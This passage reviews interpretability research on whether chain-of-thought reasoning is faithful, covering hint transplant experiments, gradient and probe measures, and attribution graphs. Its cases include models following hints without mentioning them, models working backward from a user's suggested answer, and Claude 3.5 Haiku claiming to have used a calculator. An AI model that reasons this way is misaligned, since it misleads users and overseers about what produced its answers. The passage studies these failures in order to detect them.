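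In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined where in the text such a bias builds up. They had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, answer each MMLU question 100 times with a professor's wrong hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of responses giving the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

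They put the first sentence of this chain after the unhinted prompt and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Because the prompt no longer contained the hint, any rise in how often the model gave the suggested answer had to come from the transplanted text. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence, and the model did not immediately backtrack from the biased steps.

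Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases a long series of choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it, and whether to recheck a step. These small biases can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time, and each of 20 sentences multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.15. The odds then rise by a factor of about 16, which raises the probability to about 65%. No single sentence adds more than 4 percentage points, so a researcher looking for one decisive step would not find one.

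The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this account than it looks, because the researchers picked chains that ended in the suggested answer. An unhinted model also reaches that answer some of the time, and transplanting one of those chains would probably produce a rising curve too. The curves show that the effect comes through the text and builds up slowly. Attributing the bias to the hint would require comparing them with curves from unhinted chains that ended in the same answer.

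Another of their results avoids this problem because it covers all the chains they generated, whatever the answer. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to question its own argument. A reader could not detect this change from a single chain.

The transplants measure only the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect as well, the researchers would have to put unhinted reasoning, cut off at the same points, after the hinted prompt.

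### Measuring the direct route with gradients and masks

Swapping texts requires a second run without the hint, which is easy in an experiment but often impossible in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance what the hint is. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that need only one prompt, one chain of thought and one answer. They calculate the size of the gradient at each token, add up these sizes over the prompt and divide by the total:

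Grad-DE = gradient sizes over the prompt / gradient sizes over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer

A second measure, Grad-Nec, puts the reasoning tokens in the numerator instead. If the gradient sizes add up to 3 over the prompt, 6 over the reasoning and 1 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. Grad-DE is an indicator of the direct route because gradients don't pass through the choice of the written tokens, so it leaves out any influence the prompt had on the words of the reasoning.

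Grad-DE is a rough measure, though. It covers the whole prompt, including the question, which a model may legitimately use again before it answers. Its value also depends on the length of the reasoning. If the chain in the example had twice as many tokens with the same average gradient, the total would rise to 16 and Grad-DE would fall to 0.19, although the answer would be as sensitive to the prompt as before. Grad-DE also uses only the size of each gradient, so it does not show which answer the prompt makes more likely.

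The same researchers also measure the direct route by blocking the answer tokens' attention to the prompt and recording how much the distribution of answers changes. The answer can still use information that attention heads have already copied from the hint into the vectors of the reasoning tokens. That information counts as part of the reasoning under this method, but as direct when the texts are swapped. Two studies can therefore report different direct effects for the same model and both be correct.

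To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on hinted GPQA questions where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As they had predicted, Qwen had the lower Grad-DE and the higher Grad-Nec. A measure that blocks the answer's access to the reasoning ranked the models in the opposite order from the one expected. But a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time, and the check assumes that mentioning the hint shows the reasoning is faithful. The researchers describe their measures as diagnostics, not "definitive causal tests".

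### Training that favours the direct route

A more informative experiment in the same paper shows how a model can learn to rely on a hint without writing about it. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on multiplication and division problems. Each problem came with a remark that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number, and the guess was right 75% of the time. The model received a reward for correct answers, whatever it wrote in its reasoning, so it could reach 75% accuracy just by copying the guess.

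With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy levelled off at about that figure. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often as training went on, but the professor's number rarely appeared in its reasoning. To see which route the hint took, the researchers changed the number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random one. They then compared how far each change shifted the distribution of answers:

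score = (shift from the reasoning − shift from the prompt) / (shift from the reasoning + shift from the prompt)

If changing the number in the reasoning shifts the answers by 0.3 and changing it in the prompt shifts them by 0.1, the score is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5. A negative score means that the prompt has the larger effect. The score fell further below zero as ordinary training continued.

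The researchers also tested four changes to the training method that reduce how much the model can learn from direct links between prompt and answer. All four made the model mention the hint much more often. The most successful one updates the model's parameters using only the computations at the reasoning tokens. It also gave clearly better accuracy when the professor was wrong. This change and the two that act on the answer's attention to the prompt kept the score near or above zero.

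Some of the difference in scores may reflect how often the number appears in the reasoning. If the model never writes the number down, the reasoning contains no number to change, and the prompt will appear to have most of the influence even if the hint affected the calculation in some other way. This makes it harder to explain the rise in wrong answers copied from the professor, since a model that did the arithmetic would not reproduce an arbitrary wrong guess.

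The training changes seem to affect whether the reasoning mentions the hint more than whether the model follows it. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed them about equally often after ordinary training and after the most successful of the changed methods. Under ordinary training, the share of followed hints that the reasoning mentioned fell over time. Under the changed method, that share stayed at about 90% by the looser of two counts.

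### Answers that a probe can predict in advance

If a model's answer is already fixed before it starts to write its reasoning, the reasoning can't have produced that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The questions had two possible answers and contained no hints. One task was to judge whether a sentence about a historical event contained an anachronism.

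At the last token before the reasoning, the researchers averaged the residual stream over runs that later ended in "yes" and over runs that ended in "no". The difference between the two averages served as a probe. They rated it by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" run above a random "no" run, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning, first with three dots and then with a version that contained a mistake. The ranges cover the five models:

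| Task | AUC of the probe | Answer changes without reasoning | Answer changes with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms, the probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly and the models hardly need their reasoning, yet wrong reasoning changes most of their answers. Reasoning can therefore change an answer that was predictable in advance. For logical deduction, the probe is much less accurate, but removing the reasoning still rarely changes the answer. Perhaps the models can work out some of these answers at the answer token, without settling them earlier or relying on the reasoning.

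To test whether the direction found by the probe affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the residual stream along it. This changed correct answers to wrong ones much more often than adding random vectors of the same size did, especially in the two biggest models. Without steering, one model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw. With steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In another case, the steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

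The two examples suggest different routes. The false claim about Messi supports the new answer, so the steering may have worked through the text. The remark about limes contradicts the new answer, so something other than the text must have produced that answer. But the researchers steered at every generated token, including those in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the answer directly. Steering only during the reasoning would be a better test. Many of the steered texts also made little sense. In a random sample of 200, a judge model classified 47 as having a false premise that supported the conclusion, 40 as having true premises that did not support it, and 108 as having both a false premise and an unsupported conclusion.

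Steering had a negligible effect in GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models determine more of their answers within the reasoning. Alternatively, this form of steering may not work well on them.

### When the hint can be decoded but may not be used

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) applied probes to the reasoning that follows a hint. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions in which the hint was an expert's suggestion, a metadata tag, or an answer the model had supposedly already given. Each option served as the suggested answer in turn. For the expert and metadata hints, they removed reasoning chains containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", and trained probes to recover the suggested answer from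 the residual stream.

For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 identified the suggested answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing, in the middle and recovered to 95% by the end. Information about the hint therefore fades from the residual stream at the current token and returns as the answer approaches. Attention heads can retrieve it from the prompt at any time, so it can have an effect later without being present throughout.

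The late probe's accuracy at the end of the reasoning was high even in cases where the model did not follow the hint. Across all datasets and types of hint, it was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma, and lower but well above chance for Llama. The probe must therefore detect something about the hint itself, not just the answer that the model is about to give, which is often the suggested one. The result also shows that information about the hint can be present without determining the answer. A model might retrieve a suggestion in order to reject it, or attention heads might pick it up simply because it names an option.

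Zaman and Srivastava found similar traces with the logit lens. In reasoning that didn't mention the hint, words such as "Stanford" or "professor" sometimes appeared among the top five predictions from an attention layer's output. They often appeared near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The traces at numbered steps would fit the idea that the hint shapes the structure of the argument, but the logit lens can't show whether the model would have written different words without these traces.

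The dip in the middle may be compatible with nudged reasoning, which requires the hint to influence sentences throughout the chain. A bias in the early steps can continue through the text alone, because the model reads those steps again at every later token. A hint could also make the model less likely to check its work even where the suggested letter can't be recovered. The two studies used different models, so this explanation remains a guess until someone applies both methods to the same chains.

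Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would switch to the suggested answer. The probes' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82. They then looked only at cases where the final answer matched the hint, and tried to separate switches from cases where the model had given the same answer without the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better, though only slightly for Llama.

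A probe could succeed even if the model had not selected the suggested answer before it began to reason. In the comparison with GPT-5-nano, a switch is by definition a case where the unhinted answer differs from the suggested one, so the probe could be detecting which answer the model would have given without the hint. It could also be detecting how uncertain the model was, which Guo and colleagues' repeated runs showed strongly affects whether a hint of a given strength changes the answer.

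Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on help cause the switch. One way to find out would be to block attention to the hint at different stages. If blocking it only while the model writes its reasoning restored the original answer, the hint would have needed that stage to take effect, whether through the words or through the vectors behind them. If blocking it only at the answer restored the original answer, the late return of the information would help cause the switch. Either test should include questions where the model resisted the hint, since the probes can recover the suggestion there too.

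## How an attribution graph is built and read

Activation patching can show that a component helps turn the hint into the answer, but researchers still have to work out what information the component carries. An attribution graph breaks the computation into smaller steps that a person can label. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. It links the input tokens to the output through features, which are learned directions in the model's activations that tend to stand for one interpretable thing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The next section covers one of the second paper's examples, in which the user suggests an answer to a maths problem.

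### Replacing neurons with features

A single neuron in a feed-forward layer often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate a feed-forward layer. Its units, called features, far outnumber the layer's neurons, but only a few are active at any token.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the imitated output ŷ_ℓ are:

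a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + ... + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The encoder E determines what each feature responds to, and the decoders D determine what the feature adds to each layer's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the layer's real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which on average 235 are active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features has an error of about 11.5%.

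Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produce a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph leaves out. If this reinforcement does happen in the model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

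### Making the substitute match on one prompt

When the transcoder replaces all of the model's feed-forward layers, its errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the most likely next token after this replacement matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Ameisen and colleagues give no such figure for Haiku, whose transcoder has the larger reconstruction error.

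To study a single prompt, they correct the substitute in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales vectors before each layer (normalisation).
2. At every layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the real feed-forward output, and add the difference back as a constant. These constants become error nodes in the graph.
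3. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values.

The corrected substitute reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even a transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply every feed-forward output.

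The third step makes the effects between features linear. Once the attention weights are fixed, doubling what a feature writes to the residual stream doubles what a head copies from that feature. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active.

### Computing the edges

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. A feature that is active at two token positions gets two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is:

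edge from s to t = activation of s × effective weight from s to t

The effective weight sums all the routes through the residual stream and attention heads that don't pass through another feature. Researchers compute it by running a backward pass from the target with the nonlinear parts frozen. One pass gives all the edges into that target, so the compute grows with the number of active features. For tokens and error nodes, the formula uses their vectors directly, without a separate activation.

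In the helium case, suppose that one feature is active at the letter in the user's remark and responds to users naming (B), and another is active at the last token of the prompt and promotes the output "B". With invented numbers, the edges might be:

| Source | Target | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "B" in the hint | "User names (B)" | | 3 |
| Token "believe" in the hint | "User names (B)" | | 1 |
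| "User names (B)" | "Say B" | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Error node | "Say B" | | 0.5 |
| "Say B" | Logit of "B" | 2.5 × 1.2 | 3 |
| "User names (B)" | Logit of "B" | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |

The edges into an active feature add up to its activation. "User names (B)" receives 3 + 1 = 4, and "say B" receives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Together the two features add 3 + 1 = 4 to the logit of "B".

To read the graph, a researcher starts at the output and follows the largest edges back. Most of the logit comes from "say B", which gets most of its input from "user names (B)". That feature depends mainly on the letter in the hint. A graph for the logit of "D" (helium) would show whether the hint also lowers that logit. Since the edges into a logit are linear, subtracting the edges into one logit from those into the other gives the edges for the logit difference.

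As with gradient scores, the graph for the final answer treats a written chain of thought as fixed input. To trace how the hint influenced the reasoning, researchers need another graph whose output token is a word from the chain of thought, such as "hydrogen".

### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. They first replace each edge by its absolute value and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all its paths. If A is the matrix of these normalised edges, the influences are:

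B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the helium graph, the letter in the hint supplies 3/4 of the input to "user names (B)". That feature supplies 4/5 of the input to "say B", which supplies 3/4 of the input to the logit. The path through all three edges has an influence of 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.45. The path that skips "say B" adds 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, so the letter's total influence is about 0.64. The same calculation gives about 0.21 for "believe" and 0.15 for the error node. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that lowers the logit of "B" counts as much as one that raises it.

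By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. A hint that acts through many weak features is more likely to disappear from the graph than one that acts through a few strong features, even if the weak features have a large combined effect.

The researchers then label the remaining features from the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. They group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three of the active features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. For this prompt it only matters that the word starts with "D", so the researchers group the three together. Without grouping, a concept may be spread across many features.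 Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them.

Mislabelled features can lead to a wrong interpretation of the graph. In a study of addition, the researchers mistook a feature that detects numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They noticed the error because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum. There is no complete list of opinions to test in the same way. A feature labelled "user names (B)" might respond to any letter in brackets, and a researcher would have to vary the letter, the speaker and the wording to find out.

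### What an edge claims

An edge of 2 from "user names (B)" to "say B" means that, on this prompt and with attention fixed, the first feature contributes 2 to the second one's input without going through another feature. This contribution is measured against the first feature being at zero, as in zero ablation, rather than at its value in the unhinted run, so the hint is not necessarily responsible for all of it. If "say B" had an activation of 1 without the hint, the hint would have raised it by only 1.5, but the hinted graph would still show 2.5. Comparing it with a graph of the unhinted run would show the smaller increase.

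An edge also doesn't directly predict what happens if the source is removed. Setting "user names (B)" to zero in the helium graph lowers "say B" from 2.5 to 0.5. The logit then falls by 3.4, with 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 coming through "say B" and 1 coming directly. But if the threshold of "say B" is 0.6, it switches off entirely and the logit falls by 4. In the original model, other components may also change in ways the substitute doesn't include.

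The largest uncertainty is whether the original model works the way the graph shows. A transcoder can produce the right outputs in a different way, so a graph built with transcoders is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test the hypothesis, researchers change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues did this for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation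 of the state, although the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Some results that appear to confirm a graph are weaker evidence than others. The interventions fix the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers, and a direct effect on a feature in that range has to agree with the graph because both come from the same weights. Only effects beyond that range, especially on the model's output, test the graph. Researchers also often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changes. This can show that a feature is able to affect the answer, but not how much it contributed at its normal activation. Random features provide a useful control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group with the same number of random features from the same layers, chosen from outside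 all the groups.

### How well graphs predict the model's behaviour

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. This is fairly good, but the test ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes features that activate each other from those that suppress each other.

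Another test changed activations in both the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a long path from a hint near the start of the computation to the output is less certain than any one of its steps.

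Error nodes limit how far back a graph can go. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through features rather than from error nodes. It would be 0.85 in the helium example. On one real prompt about how to reach patent examiners, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. For a malware request with deliberately garbled spelling, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

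Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So if a graph contains no clear path from the hint, the method may have missed one. They also say that they published examples where the method worked, so the published graphs can't show how common a mechanism is.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, which is its biggest limitation for tracing hints. The graph can show that a head copied information from the hint to the last token, but not why the head attended to the hint. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this limitation made the graph "essentially useless".

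One of them has almost the same form as the helium question. Haiku is asked when World War II ended and correctly picks "(B) 1945" over 1776 and 1865. The graph traces the answer to the letter "B" and to a feature for the tokens that follow it. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer by determining which option the attention heads attend to.

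Persuasion seems to work through the same part of the computation, since Sun and colleagues found that it acts mainly by moving a dominant head's attention from one option to another. Because an attribution graph holds attention weights fixed, it would show the persuaded model copying a letter from one of the options but might entirely omit the argument that moved the attention there. The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues use to test their graphs don't solve this, because they also hold attention fixed.

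Graphs also omit inactive features, so they can miss part of how a hint works if it suppresses a feature, as Chen and colleagues suspect "Are you sure?" may do. If a feature for helium were active in the unhinted run and inactive in the hinted one, the hinted graph would not contain it. Researchers can add such a feature by hand once they have identified it, and comparing the two runs is a good way to find candidates.

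### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Before a head converts its scores into weights, its score for an earlier position depends on two vectors, the residual stream x at the current position and the residual stream z at the earlier one:

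score = xᵀ W z

The matrix W contains the head's learned weights. If each vector is a sum of features plus a remainder, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pairing of a part of one vector with a part of the other, and these terms add up to the score. Suppose x has a feature for "an answer letter is needed", z has a feature for "the user's opinion", and each also has a remainder. The four terms might be 2.0 for the two features together, 0.5 and 0.3 for each feature with the other vector's remainder, and −0.1 for the two remainders, which gives a score of 2.7. The head would then attend to the hint mainly because an answer letter is needed and the user has offered an opinion.

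This explains the hint's score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. If the hint's score is 2.7 and the correct option's is 1.7, the hint gets e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as much attention as that option. If the option's score rises to 3.7 and the hint's stays the same, the hint gets only 0.37 times as much. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have to look for the important competing ones by hand.

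They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to know which heads to explain. This is difficult between distant layers, because information can pass through a huge number of combinations of heads. They therefore use sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream at every layer into features, and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. These features don't replace the feed-forward layers, so the effects through those layers are no longer linear, and the edges may depend more closely on the particular prompt.

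For the question about World War II, the extended method identified heads that attend more to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option (B) and adding them to another option supported this account. The researchers could not fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

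Another example concerns how Haiku judges a stated answer. When it is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others if it doesn't. Haiku doesn't seem to work out the colour first and then compare. Changing the colour features that these heads read was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". A model might check a user's suggestion in a similar way, but Kamath and colleagues did not test this. None of their examples, which also include repeating a name from earlier in the text and finding a word's opposite, contains a hint. It is therefore still unclear whether the method can explain why a head attends to a suggested answer.

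### Neurons and automatic descriptions

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and grouping its features takes a lot of human work. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid both by tracing the model's own neurons and automating the interpretation. They multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient, using a form of relevance propagation, and keep the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the sum of the five largest output logits. They then group neurons that respond to similar input tokens and have similar effects on the output, and use language models to write and score a description of each group.

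They use neurons because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found that graphs of neurons can be about as compact as graphs of sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures. The results are compatible, because the 2026 paper compares neurons with sparse autoencoder features, not transcoder features, and a compact graph can still be hard to interpret.

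On the Dallas question, ADAG found groups in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that resemble those in the earlier graphs. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The team also studied a prompt in which an impatient user asks about five leftover pills and sometimes gets harmful advice. Silencing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, though it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%.

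The labels did not always predict the effects. Silencing a group called "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate of harmful advice to 0%, although the label might suggest an increase. Automatic descriptions therefore need the same tests as human ones. ADAG also holds attention fixed, so switching from features to neurons doesn't help explain why a model attends to a hint.

### Replications and open tools

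In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and examined sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The substitute model built from the transcoder predicted the same token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the sentence and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found features with related roles. The texts that activated one of the most influential features made it look like a "greater than" feature, but it promoted late years almost regardless of the input, favouring 62 even when the year in the sentence ended in 90. Goodfire suggests that features may look different in isolation than in combination. This is another reason not to rely on a feature's label until an intervention has confirmed it.

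In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report replacement scores of about 0.8. Training on the Llama model took 17 hours on eight graphics processors, so many university groups could use the method, at least for small models. Their graphs also leave attention unexplained, and they list this as the first thing to improve.

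Researchers can use existing transcoders instead of training their own. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced an open tool, developed with Anthropic, that generates attribution graphs on demand. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published joint replications and extensions. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of these tools, now also offers one from the OpenMOSS group that includes features for attention and traces attention scores. A graph of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B could show which features make the model's opinion heads attend to the user's remark, which Chen and colleagues' patching experiments were not designed to identify.

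## Working backward from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace a hint into one step of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. A user had mentioned getting 4 as the answer to a maths problem. In its chain of thought, Haiku gave a value for a cosine, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. According to the graph, it had obtained that value by dividing 4 by 5. In backward reasoning like this, the model derives an intermediate step from the suggested answer but presents it as if the answer were not yet known.

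### Three maths prompts

The researchers compared this chain of thought with two others. In one, Haiku has to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it gets its answer by computing the square root of 64, which is 8. The written reasoning describes the same step, so this chain of thought is faithful.

In the other case, Haiku has to find cos(23423), and the user suggests no answer. Haiku can't work this out directly. It gives a value and writes that it used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call making up an answer without regard for the truth "bullshitting", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

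They can't rule out a computation that the graph missed. For example, the model might favour digits that are common in cosines. The cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1, so its first decimal digit is 9 about 29% of the time and 8 about 12% of the time. A model that used these frequencies would still be guessing, but not arbitrarily.

The hinted prompt asks for the same cosine, but the user adds that they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku now gives the cosine as 0.8, which leads to the user's answer because 5 × 0.8 = 4.

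The value 0.8 is wrong for the cosine of 23,423, whether the angle is in radians or degrees. In radians, the angle is 3,727 full turns plus about 5.568 radians, and its cosine is about 0.755. In degrees, it is 65 full turns plus 23 degrees, and its cosine is about 0.921.

The suggested answer is less obviously wrong. Five times the true cosine is about 3.78 if the angle is in radians and 4.60 if it is in degrees, so whether 4 is right depends on the unit and the rounding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the hint as incorrect. The case doesn't depend on this, because it concerns where the 0.8 came from.

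### From 4 back to 0.8

The problem can be written as answer = 5 × cosine. Someone who knows the cosine multiplies it by 5 to get the answer. Someone who has only the suggested answer can rearrange the equation:

cosine = answer / 5 = 4 / 5 = 0.8

The graph for the digit "8" in "0.8" contains this division. A group of features labelled "say 8" promotes the digit, and a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8" supplies the result. Features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" are further back in the graph. The 4 comes from the user's remark, and the 5 comes partly from the prompt and partly from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in Haiku's reply. Haiku must therefore have written that phrase before it chose the number to multiply.

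Haiku does not write the division in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and wrongly presents "4/5 → 0.8" as part of the arithmetic the model wrote. It is the label Lindsey and colleagues gave to a group of features. If Haiku had written the division down, a reader could have seen that the cosine came from the user's answer.

The multiplication that follows may be an ordinary forward calculation. Once "0.8" is in the text, 5 × 0.8 gives 4 with or without the hint. The hint can therefore affect the answer indirectly, by determining a step in the written reasoning that the answer depends on. Replacing the chain of thought with dots might well change the answer, so a researcher who used only that test could conclude that the reasoning was genuine.

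### Two tests of the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited each main group of features in the original model. Inhibiting any of them reduced the activity of the groups that depend on it. When the researchers inhibited "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8", Haiku became less likely to write a value beginning with 8. Inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved its response away from 0.8.

The changes in Haiku's response are the best evidence, because the intervention method guarantees some of the changes between features. The effect of inhibiting the "4" features is especially informative, since a model working from the angle would not need the suggested answer at this point. But inhibiting number features could also disturb arithmetic in general. Replacing the "4" features with "3" features would be a more specific test, like the earlier experiment that replaced Texas with California. If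 the model is reasoning backward, it should then write 0.6.

The researchers ran a similar test by varying the user's suggested answer in the prompt, and Haiku consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new suggestion. When they varied the suggestion in the square-root prompt, Haiku always computed √64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, "despite some second-guessing along the way".

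This second test needs no access to the model's internals, but it is less specific. A chain of reasoning could end at the suggested answer because the model chose a cosine that gives that answer, or because it wrote a cosine that doesn't and then multiplied incorrectly. The graph supports the first explanation, at least for the answer 4. Suggesting 7 would be a harder case, because the cosine would have to be 1.4 and no cosine exceeds 1. A model that only worked backward would write the impossible value, while one that also checked its steps would have to give up either the multiplication or the suggested answer.

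The square-root result doesn't show that the hint had no effect. If Haiku gives a certain wrong answer in 0.1% of unhinted runs, even a hint that multiplies the odds by 4.5 raises the rate to only about 0.45%. The second-guessing suggests that the hint affected the wording. The two prompts differ in how the model gets its intermediate value, but the hint probably has some influence in both.

### Guessing, checking and planning

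Varying the suggestion also helps to distinguish backward reasoning from other ways of arriving at a cosine. These are the expected results if the user suggests 3 instead of 4:

| What the model does | Where the cosine comes from | Effect of suggesting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates | The angle | The cosine stays correct |
| Guesses | Digit frequencies or chance | No systematic change |
| Checks the suggestion | The angle, for comparison with the suggestion | The cosine stays correct and the model reports the mismatch |
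| Reasons backward | The suggestion divided by 5 | The cosine becomes 0.6 |

A reader can't always tell from a single response whether the model calculated the cosine, guessed it or worked backward from the suggested answer. A model that guesses may write 0.8 by luck, and one that works backward may produce the correct cosine. For example, if the user had suggested 3.776, the model could have divided it by 5 to get 0.755, the correct cosine for the angle in radians, without calculating the cosine.

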